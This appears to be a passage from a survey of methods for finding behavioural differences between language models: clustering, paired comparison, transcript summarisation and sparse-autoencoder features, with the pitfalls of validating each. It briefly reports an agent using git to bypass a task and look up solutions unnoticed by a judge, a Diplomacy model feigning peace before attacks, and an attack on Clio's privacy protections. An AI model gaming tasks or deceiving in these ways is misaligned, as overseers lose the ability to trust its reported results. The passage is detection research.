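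### Fitting labels to a whole dataset

After finishing their work, the developers noticed that their idea resembled an earlier one. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) also describe texts with short natural-language statements, but choose the statements by how well they jointly fit the data. Each statement is a predicate, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", that a language model can mark as true or false for any text.

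Software can't adjust a sentence in small steps, so the method first searches for directions in the space of text embeddings, which it can adjust numerically. It then sorts sample texts by how closely they match a direction and asks a language model what distinguishes the texts at one end. It keeps the suggested predicates whose true and false values best track the direction. Finally, it repeatedly finds the predicate that contributes least to the fit and searches for a better one. LLM-driven feature discovery has no such step, so several of its clusters can describe the same thing, but it is simpler and needs no repeated fitting.

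A set of clusters can fit the data well overall and still merge distinct categories. Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested their method on encyclopedia entries with known topics, where animals and plants each made up 7% of the texts. The method learned one cluster, "a specific species of plant or animal", that covered 14%. A cluster containing exactly these two topics would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for each, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The measured scores were close to this, at 0.65 for animals and 0.68 for plants. The merged label is accurate and easy to understand, so someone who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect two categories. Such a merger would matter a great deal if the categories were harmless mistakes and deliberate deception.

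*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for clustering millions of real conversations. The system extracts the answer to the same question from each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and clusters the answers. A language model names the clusters, and Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of specific ones. An analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to dark comedies instead of reading 20,000 cluster names.

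In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers generated these conversations from a list of topics, so the result supports using Clio to measure common topics much more than using it to find unusual conduct by a model. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may give diverse clusters overly broad labels and is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary runs, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts to protect users' privacy.

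Clio is better at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It once grouped many requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff who investigated the accounts found coordinated abuse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack designed to get past Clio's privacy protections and extract private information from its summaries.

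### Comparing two responses to the same prompt

A language model that labels responses one at a time can miss habits that look ordinary in any single response. Paired comparison, which shows the labelling model two models' responses to the same prompt, makes these habits easier to notice, but it hides any that both models share.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, developed an influential version. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives five prompts at a time with both responses and proposes axes along which the models differ, such as tone, from formal to friendly. The researchers call these axes "vibes". After GPT-4o has gone through 20 prompts, the method keeps the axes that came up most often. Two smaller language models then act as judges and decide, for each pair in a separate set, which response ranks higher on each axis. The separability score measures how consistently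 an axis distinguishes the models:

separability = (pairs where A ranks higher − pairs where B ranks higher) ÷ all pairs

If model A is friendlier in 40 of 100 pairs, model B is friendlier in 10, and the other 50 are ties, the score is 0.30. VibeCheck drops axes that score below 0.05 and axes on which the two judges barely agree.

Next, a simple classifier uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which response. GPT-4o receives the pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for differences that the current axes miss. Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The classifier was right 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. It reached 72% with ten generic axes that GPT-4o had written to cover common differences between models, so the method beat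 the generic axes only after it had used the classifier's errors.

Language models that compare two texts often favour one position, such as the first. Dunlap and colleagues run each judge model twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. This removes verdicts that depend only on position, but it doubles the number of calls and can discard real differences too small to outweigh the position bias.

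To test whether VibeCheck finds the same differences that people do, Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier project in which 200 annotators had compared answers from people and from GPT-3.5. VibeCheck recovered most of the annotators' ten observations. It missed that GPT-3.5 may fabricate facts, and that GPT-3.5 sticks to the literal question where people digress or infer a hidden meaning. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o missed these because they relate to weaknesses of GPT models in general. VibeCheck also returned three separate axes, for longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers, that all matched one human observation. So these methods can split one behaviour across several labels, as well as merge different behaviours.

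Three rounds of discovery with 20 prompts each cover at most 60 pairs. A difference that appears in one pair in a hundred has about a 45% chance of appearing in 60 random pairs. Dunlap and colleagues also report that repeated runs can produce different vibes, and that large gaps in accuracy can obscure other differences. When they compared two models on mathematics, they used only problems that both had solved, so the remaining differences were in presentation and explanation.

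Kempf and colleagues keep the comparison but extract differences from every prompt, 1,000 in their experiments. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. **Extraction.** Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one prompt with both responses and lists the differences, stating which model shows each property more strongly.
2. **Masking.** Software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with the same placeholder and stores the original names.
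3. **Embedding and reduction.** An embedding model converts each difference into a long list of numbers. Two standard techniques, PCA and UMAP, shorten the list to 128 numbers and then to 30, while trying to keep similar descriptions close together.
4. **Clustering.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups among the shortened lists.
5. **Summary.** Gemini turns each group into one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
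6. **Direction.** The stored names show which model each description referred to. The majority decides the direction, and clusters with a majority below 65% are dropped.

Masking puts "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same cluster, where they count against each other. Without it, they might fall into different clusters and both look like consistent findings. If 30 of the 40 descriptions in a cluster refer to model A, its share is 75% and the hypothesis is kept. If only 24 do, the share is 60% and the cluster is dropped.

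The 65% rule removes noise, but it can also remove real differences. One model might be more formal than another in legal answers and less formal in casual conversation. If all the descriptions of formality end up in one cluster, the votes could cancel out and the pipeline would miss both differences. Opposite descriptions could cause a similar problem, because phrases like "more verbose" and "more concise" concern the same subject and may have similar embeddings. If a cluster contains 20 descriptions of model A as more verbose and 20 of model B as more concise, all 40 agree about the models, but the vote is 50–50 and the pipeline drops the cluster.

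Clustering with HDBSCAN will probably miss a striking difference that is described only once or twice, because the algorithm leaves isolated items out to keep clusters cleaner. Clio uses k-means instead, which assigns every item to a cluster even if it fits poorly. An investigator interested in rare behaviour could read the descriptions HDBSCAN leaves out separately.

Asking a language model to list differences can lead it to invent some. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the documentation for a tool called Docent, warns that a language model asked to compare two records is likely to produce a difference even if it isn't valid. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to validate them. Randomly invented differences should mostly cancel out over 1,000 prompts, but systematic ones would not. If the labelling model tended to describe the first response as more detailed, and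 model A always came first, the result would be a large cluster with a clear majority for model A. Kempf and colleagues randomly swap the order of the responses when a judge later checks the hypotheses, which helps to catch such errors, but swapping the order during extraction as well would help to prevent them.

Researchers can also compare groups of records instead of matched pairs. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) maps the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and highlights regions where one model's actions are unusually dense. One map showed a cluster, unique to the model MiniMax M2.5, of operations in git, software that programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent was using git to bypass the task entirely, and its score dropped significantly once the researchers closed the loophole.

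A language model reading a single action could easily have missed this. Agents on the coding test SWE-bench had similarly used a git command to look up the official solution in a project's history. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an action of this kind, it rated the action as non-suspicious. Programmers routinely consult a project's history, so the command looks ordinary without the context of the test, but it stood out in the comparison with other models.

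### Summarising long records in stages

Chat responses are short enough to compare side by side, but agents produce much longer transcripts. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* reports that some transcripts contain hundreds of thousands of tokens each. Hierarchical summarisation shortens them in stages until one language model can read the whole collection.

Yan and colleagues used it alongside their autoencoder pipeline to study how a model's play in Diplomacy changed during training. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each game record of about 50,000 tokens into a timeline of about 10,000 tokens that summarised every phase. The instructions required exact quotations of every message the player sent and every entry in its diary. In the second stage, Gemini condensed 36 timelines from the same training batch into one summary of about 10,000 tokens. It had to look for common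 patterns, differences between the best and worst games, and new strategies, and to cite the game behind each major observation. Claude Opus 4.5 then received 50 batch summaries in order and proposed 14 hypotheses about changes over training.

This design lets a model connect events that are far apart. One hypothesis was that the player increasingly proposed peace or demilitarised zones just before attacking. To detect this, a model must read both the message and the later move, and a short excerpt may not contain both. Other hypotheses were that the player increasingly focused on attacking Germany, played riskier openings, and collapsed less often in the first years of the game.

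The first stage shortens each game by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of 36, so on average a game of 50,000 tokens contributes about 280 tokens to the final input. Details that seem incidental at either stage are lost. The autoencoder pipeline found that the player had begun to adopt an imperial persona with royal titles and to correct itself mid-thought. Yan and colleagues report that the summariser largely missed both behaviours. The titles appeared in messages, which the first stage was supposed to quote in full, so they were probably lost in the second. The self-corrections may have been lost in the first stage, because its instructions didn't require quotations from the player's reasoning.

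The final step also shows how sample answers can influence results. The instructions to Claude included an invented hypothesis as a sample answer, "Increasing Aggression", about a defiant tone with frequent ultimatums and rejected demands. Claude's first hypothesis was "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", about a defiant, arrogant or dictatorial tone, "including issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". Its second was "Increasing Diplomatic Deception", which resembles another sample name in the instructions, "Increasing Deception". Yan and colleagues do not comment on the overlap.

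The behaviour may still be real, since the autoencoder pipeline separately found a rise in ultimatums. But Yan and colleagues list ultimatums among the details that the summariser largely missed, so the wording of Claude's hypothesis may have come more from the sample than from the summaries. Samples from an unrelated game would have shown Claude the required format with less risk of giving away the answer.

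Docent, which Meng, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Introducing Docent* (2025), lets an investigator return to the transcripts with new questions instead of relying on one fixed set of summaries. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) announced a redesigned version in June, when the tool was in public alpha. The investigator now types a question, and an AI coding agent writes a plan that combines database queries with steps in which a language model reads text. In one sample plan, a query selects 100 transcripts, a model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each, and another model sorts these notes into 5 to 10 categories.

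The plan follows the same steps of reading, condensing and grouping as the other designs, but the investigator can inspect or change each one. When categories are too broad, Transluce suggests clustering again within each one until a developer could see what to fix. The search is narrower, though, because a model asked about mistakes will mostly write about mistakes. To find behaviours without naming them in advance, an investigator has to keep the first question as open as possible. Transluce's examples include a request for a general overview of a collection.

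## How to check that a label is right

A feature's label summarises the texts that make the feature fire. We can check the label by using it to predict whether the feature will fire on new texts, then using software to compute whether it does. A behaviour label records how one language model interpreted a transcript. People usually find this kind of label easier to understand, but it isn't directly tied to the target model's computation, and we can check it only against more text.

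A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature without describing what the feature does. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that labels based on activating texts are correlational, because they don't specify what would change in the model's computation if someone suppressed the feature. A feature that activates on apologies might make the model apologise more, affect something else, or do almost nothing.

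### Predicting where a feature fires

In the usual test, a judge sees the label and some passages that weren't used to write it, and the label is scored by how well the judge predicts the feature's activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares several versions of this test. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection, the judge only decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the feature fires on. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context in which the feature fires on them can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

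People also rated how well 81 labels fitted passages on which the features fired. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the simulation scores and 0.59 with the detection scores. The automatic scores therefore match human opinion fairly well across many features, but can easily be wrong about a particular one.

A high score can also overstate how well a label predicts when a feature fires in ordinary text. Test sets often contain equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, but most features rarely fire in ordinary text. Suppose a judge using the label classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the feature fires in 10 of 1,000 passages. The judge will correctly pick out 9 of the 10, but also wrongly pick out 99 of the other 990. The feature fires in only 9 of the 108 passages the judge picks, or about 8%.

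The non-firing passages are usually random, so they seldom reveal that a label is slightly too broad, which makes the test even easier. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) make it harder by having an agent write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't. The agent runs them through the model and revises the label when the predictions fail. One feature responded mainly to informal French in these tests, although its original label was about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology.

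With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a revised label ranked above the original for 79% of features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent could revise a label up to four times. The original was therefore often compared with four alternatives, and if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is more convincing than the overall percentage.

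Low scores are ambiguous too. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the quality of an explanation is hard to separate from the interpretability of the feature it describes. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or the labelling model may have missed a clear pattern. The pattern may also be in the feature's effect on the output of the model being studied. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a Gemma feature with a detection score of only 0.6. No simple description fits the texts that activate it, but activating it makes Gemma write words associated with reputation.

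### Features that miss similar texts

A label describes the texts on which a feature fires, and someone who reads it naturally assumes that the feature fires on all texts of that kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this assumption. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar ones, without giving it any label. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires:

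sensitivity = new passages that activate the feature ÷ all new passages

The test was applied to an autoencoder with about a million units for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they failed to activate on at least half of the passages they should have. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, the researchers had people compare passages without knowing where they came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that didn't activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did. The features therefore seem to have missed text they should have detected. The 6% may also be an underestimate for the whole dictionary, because the researchers had to exclude 79% of its features, which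 fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, so adding units to an autoencoder may give its features better labels but make them less reliable detectors.

Low sensitivity affects any comparison that counts how often a feature fires. If a feature for flattery has a sensitivity of 0.2, it might fire in 2% of a model's responses when 10% are flattering. If it misses the same share of flattery in two models, their ranking will still be right but the size of the difference will be wrong. But if one model flatters in phrases that the feature fires on and the other in phrases that it misses, the counts will differ even if both models flatter equally often.

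Feature absorption, as in the earlier example of dogs and poodles, is one cause of low sensitivity. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to represent "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that begin with the letter but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead.

Using one unit for two features can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate units would each fire with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing along the sum can rebuild the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the "short" unit to take over part of the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" unit to stay silent on that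 word.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. A general property was present in 25% of activations, and a more specific one was present in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the unit for the general property fired only when the specific one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the activations that had the general property.

In Gemma, they also checked that the "short" feature had taken over the information about spelling. Deleting the feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, deleting what remained had little effect.

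"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity was not enough to prevent it. In a search for misconduct, absorption could mean that a feature labelled "false statements" fails to activate on false claims about having run a test, because a narrower feature covers those. The general feature's label would still score well. Looking at related features together reduces this risk if the investigator recognises which ones are related.

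### Comparisons with random baselines

A feature can have an accurate label and high sensitivity without revealing anything that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies got label scores similar to those from the trained models.

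A network with random weights still receives the token "nature" as the same list of numbers each time, and its layers preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to learn a feature that fires on "nature". The label "the word 'nature'" is then correct. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers, and the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

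They then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the average label score did not show. Features in the random copies tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the finding, defended autoencoders with a similar point. They argued that features that respond to a single token are the easiest to label, so a random network full of them will score well. One quoted an earlier Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues mostly agree. They write that a high average score is not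 enough evidence of learned features, but that their result does not imply that autoencoders fail to find such features in real models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In their "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These autoencoders had label scores of 0.87–0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They conclude that current tests cannot be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

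However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have 0.6 with a perpendicular direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. The encoder, which decides when each unit fires, was also trained, and label scores depend only on when a unit fires. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly high for random firing patterns but well short of a match.

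Score differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times and calculated that two single scores should differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to count as real. By that standard, the gap between trained and soft-frozen autoencoders is probably real but small. Chanin also found that the label score could not reliably rank similar autoencoders, because retraining the same design with a different random seed changed the score about as much as changing the design.

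Causal tests check more than firing patterns. Liu and Deng used a model's weights to predict which output token a feature promotes, then switched the feature off. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching it off changed the model's preference for that token more than switching off a comparison feature did. Causal tests also need random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features could be used to change a single fact in a model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The soft-frozen autoencoder, which served as the random baseline, scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

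Some methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable properties in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. In random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, none of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery, but 11 did in a random Mistral model.

Researchers can also train the autoencoder again from a different random start and see which features return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features returned almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable ones fired less often, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that often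 fewer than half of features stay the same. The results depend on the model, the dictionary size and how similar two features must be to count as the same. When an investigator has no budget to train more than the one public autoencoder, a feature deserves extra suspicion if it rarely fires and its label mentions a fragment of a word.

How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants to claim. Comparing texts with a reader model requires features that reliably detect properties of text. It matters less whether the reader model learned those properties or merely passed them along, and a feature for the word "nature" can count that word well either way. An investigator who claims that a feature is part of how the target model decides what to do needs much more evidence, including a causal test on the target itself, because switching off a feature in Llama does not show what Grok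 computes.

### Testing hypotheses on new responses

Feature labels and behaviour labels both lead to hypotheses about how models differ, and at that point the same tests apply to both. Kempf and colleagues generate hypotheses from 1,000 prompts and test them on 500 others. A judge receives a hypothesis, a prompt and both models' responses, and decides whether the behaviour applies more to the first response, more to the second, or to neither. It isn't told which model the hypothesis favours. Two numbers summarise its verdicts:

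frequency = pairs where the behaviour applies to one response more ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the predicted model ÷ pairs where it picks either model

Jiang and colleagues had used a single measure based on the difference between the two models' rates. In terms of these verdicts, it amounts to:

combined score = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all pairs = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

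Kempf and colleagues show why this can mislead. A rule that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. A rule that always applies but is right only 55% of the time also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. The table below gives the counts for both rules on 500 pairs, along with those for two real hypotheses about a Qwen model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The counts for the two hypotheses are calculated from the published percentages.

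| Hypothesis | Right | Wrong | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but always right | 50 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Always applies, barely better than chance | 275 | 225 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 17 | 0 | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter responses | 389 | 24 | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |

The first two rows have the same combined score, but being right 50 times out of 50 is much stronger evidence than being right 275 times out of 500. A judge choosing at random would almost never achieve the first result, but would be right at least 275 times out of 500 about 1.4% of the time. If a method produced 40 worthless hypotheses that always applied, the chance that at least one would do that well is more than 40%. In the last two rows, the combined score is far higher for short responses than for harmful advice,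 although most people would want to know about the harmful advice first.

Acceptance rate, a simpler check made before the test on new prompts, is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the same responses that produced them. A hypothesis that fails this check doesn't describe the responses it came from, perhaps because a language model read too much into a list of feature names. A high acceptance rate shows only that a method's hypotheses fit the responses they came from, which can happen by chance.

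Kempf and colleagues randomly swap the two responses, which protects accuracy from a judge that favours one position. If the judge always picked the first response and model A always came first, every hypothesis favouring model A would have an accuracy of 100%. With swapping, accuracy would fall to about 50%. Frequency would still be 100%, because the judge always picks one of the two. The researchers' instructions could also raise frequency, though less, since the judge must work through four tie-breaking rules before it may answer "neither".

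Accuracy and frequency don't measure whether a hypothesis is worth knowing, so Kempf and colleagues also have GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction level, then average the ratings. To rate interestingness, the models assume the hypothesis is true and consider how much it would matter, how surprising it is and whether someone could act on it. On the abstraction scale, a statement about particular words or symbols gets 1 or 2, and one about a model's overall behavior gets 4 or 5. The hypothesis about tables in Gemini's responses scored 3.0 when it was worded in terms of tables and 1.33 when it was worded in terms of pipe and hyphen characters.

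The researchers consider the rankings more informative than the absolute scores. The harmful-advice hypothesis got 5.0 for abstraction but only 2.67 for interestingness, below the middle of the scale. It still ranked above the hypothesis about short responses, which got 1.67. Discarding every hypothesis rated below 3 for interestingness would have removed the most important finding about that model.

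### When language models write and judge the hypotheses

In these experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the hypotheses and judged whether they were true. One of the three experiments also compared two versions of Gemini. If Gemini tends to mistake confidence for expertise, it could hypothesize that a model's confident responses are "more expert" and then confirm this on 500 new prompts. New prompts protect against patterns that arise by chance, but not against a mistake the judge makes every time. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't help, because the confident response would still seem more expert in either position.

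This problem is less serious for feature labels. The same language model often writes and scores those too, but the score compares its predictions with measured activations. If the label is wrong, the predictions usually won't match. This check doesn't cover claims that a language model builds from several features, such as "model A manipulates its users".

The judge's results supported the claim that the Gemma model with a hidden assumption about its users invented facts more often than the original, with an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%. But the judge's instructions were to use only the texts provided and no outside knowledge. Under those instructions, it could detect contradictions and implausible details, but it couldn't look anything up. The claim may well be true, but testing it properly would require checking the facts.

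Using a different language model as the judge helps if the two models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes, so it is safer to add a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

Counting text patterns is the check that takes the least effort. Kempf and colleagues used a search pattern to count Markdown tables and found them in 0.7% of responses from the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 13.9% from the preview version. Mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting format, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had found a difference in table use in 11.4% of the test pairs, close to the 13.2 percentage point gap measured by counting. This agreement supports the judge's verdicts on formatting, but it is little evidence for its verdicts on flattery or deception, which have no fixed form that software could count.

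For those, people have to read some of the responses. Tian and colleagues' test of generated passages is a good example to follow. Their raters didn't know where a passage came from, and the researchers mixed in real examples and unrelated passages to check that the ratings made sense. The same design would work for behaviour, with responses from both models in random order and some pairs in which the behaviour is clearly present or absent. When a behaviour is rare, checking the positive verdicts takes little reading. The judge found harmful advice in only 17 of 500 pairs, and one person could read all 17. Finding cases the judge missed would require reading a sample of the other 483.

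Prompts written to test a hypothesis can be a harder test than another sample from the same collection. The 500 test prompts came from the same set of public chatbot conversations as the first 1,000, so a hypothesis that passes may still fail on medical questions or long programming tasks. Written prompts can also vary one detail at a time, as Karvonen and colleagues' investigator did by renaming the two parameters in the animation script. Simple arithmetic gives the correct range of the script's random numbers, so the result doesn't depend on how a language model interprets the response.

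## What each method finds in the same transcripts

Three groups of researchers have run both methods on the same text and compared the results. In all three experiments the activations came from a reader model, so both methods had only the targets' words to work with. The experiments therefore measure how much each method finds in a text, and don't measure what a target's own activations might add.

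### What sets one model apart from others

Jiang and colleagues started with differences they already knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as friendly or organised, and compared each rewritten set with the originals. They also compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for anything else. The features averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres. The top feature for a casual tone concerned slang and informal speech, but the top feature for an imaginative tone concerned groups of people gathering to share stories, which scored 0.

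As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-5 both sets of text and asked for one sentence on the main difference. These sentences scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres. When two collections differ in one large and obvious way, asking a language model to name the difference seems to work about as well as an autoencoder, or better.

The harder tests had no known answer. Jiang and colleagues looked for habits unique to each of three models, Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by comparing it with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. They also ran three two-way comparisons. One compared LLaVA-Next, which was trained to handle images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built from. The other two compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to coding problems with and without a notice telling the model that it was being evaluated, in one comparison, or running in production, in the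 other.

In both language-model baselines, Gemini first listed differences between responses to the same prompt. One baseline then summarised the lists in batches of 100 prompts, and the other sorted them into ten clusters. Every method could propose at most ten hypotheses per comparison. A judge checked each hypothesis against every response, and the score was the rate at which it held for the target model minus the highest rate among the other models.

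On average, the autoencoder's hypotheses scored higher than those of either baseline. The lists of verified hypotheses help to explain why. This table gives the highest-scoring hypothesis for each of the three targets, in percentage points:

| Target | Autoencoder method | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, often as a closing line (46.3) | Ends by inviting further interaction (46.1) |
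| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in Markdown tables (38.1) | Uses tables extensively (34.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with a confident or enthusiastic "Of course!" or similar (50.9) | Opens with engaging or reassuring remarks (13.1) |

Both methods found the same main habit in each of the three models, and for two of them they measured it at nearly the same size. The measurements differed more for Gemini, whose main habit was its way of opening a response. The autoencoder hypothesis included particular phrases, while the clustering baseline's description was loose enough that it probably fitted many of the other models' openings too.

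Much of the gap in the averages comes from the rest of the lists. The autoencoder's four verified hypotheses about Grok-4 average 33 points, and the clustering baseline's five average 15. But two of the autoencoder's four may largely describe one habit. In one example, Grok-4 received a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking about a basket. It considered several interpretations, then asked for more context and offered to reassess. That ending fits both the hypothesis about offering further help (46.3) and the one about asking for more details (45.6). A method's average per hypothesis rises if it reports its largest finding twice and falls if it adds small findings that are also true.

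Each method also found things the other didn't list. Only the autoencoder method reported corrupted special characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses (35.4 points), although these could come from how the text was stored rather than from the model. Only the language-model baselines reported the model's "TL;DR" summaries (about 17 points) and unexplained refusals (about 3 points). For LLaVA-Next, the autoencoder method found stray words such as "nobody", as in a refusal that ended "nobody likes a dirty talker", while the summarising baseline reported flawed reasoning and factual errors.

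Jiang and colleagues also counted the hypotheses that passed the judge's check with a difference of more than one percentage point. The autoencoder method did better when one model was compared with nine others, and about equally well when two models were compared. They suggest that a language model has trouble describing how one model differs from many others, and that summarising or clustering such descriptions loses more detail. A feature has a fixed definition, so software can count it in ten models as easily as in two.

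### Small patterns in a large collection

Counting should help most when a pattern is too rare to stand out to a reader. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write texts with unusual combinations: Croatian with lots of emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. They mixed ten such texts into 990 from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The autoencoder method, which looks for features that occur together despite having dissimilar labels, recovered the planted combinations. A language model that received all 1,000 texts and was asked to name up to ten correlations only sometimes found them. Its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

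In a larger test they used 10,000 texts and gave them to the language model in ten batches of 1,000. The table gives the number of batches, out of ten, in which it found each combination as the share of planted texts rose:

| Planted combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
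| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When 1% of the texts were planted, a batch contained about ten of them, and the language model found a planted combination in 19 of 40 attempts. At 0.2%, it succeeded in one of 40. The autoencoder method still recovered the combinations in the larger collection.

The two methods had slightly different tasks, though. The language model had to rank a planted combination among its ten best, competing with natural ones such as programming questions that contain code. The autoencoder method succeeded if relevant pairs appeared anywhere among its candidates, and the researchers identified those pairs with keywords they had chosen in advance. Someone who knew nothing about the Croatian texts would have to notice the pair in a long list. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes some manual effort. The result is good evidence that the autoencoder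 keeps rare patterns that a language model misses in a single reading, but weaker evidence that an investigator would spot them.

The method also found patterns that were less artificial. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion, and a judge confirmed most of these broader correlations. The correlations that the language model proposed for the same comments were also often correct, but they were generally weaker when verified. The proposed correlation between criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference in elections was zero.

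### Text about a property and text that has it

Another advantage of activation features is that they can detect behavior the text doesn't mention. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary text embeddings returned a document that discussed such loops and contained the sentence "The context memory is getting corrupted". The autoencoder search returned a document that was itself stuck, repeating the French words "de la peur et", because one of the autoencoder's features fires on such repetition.

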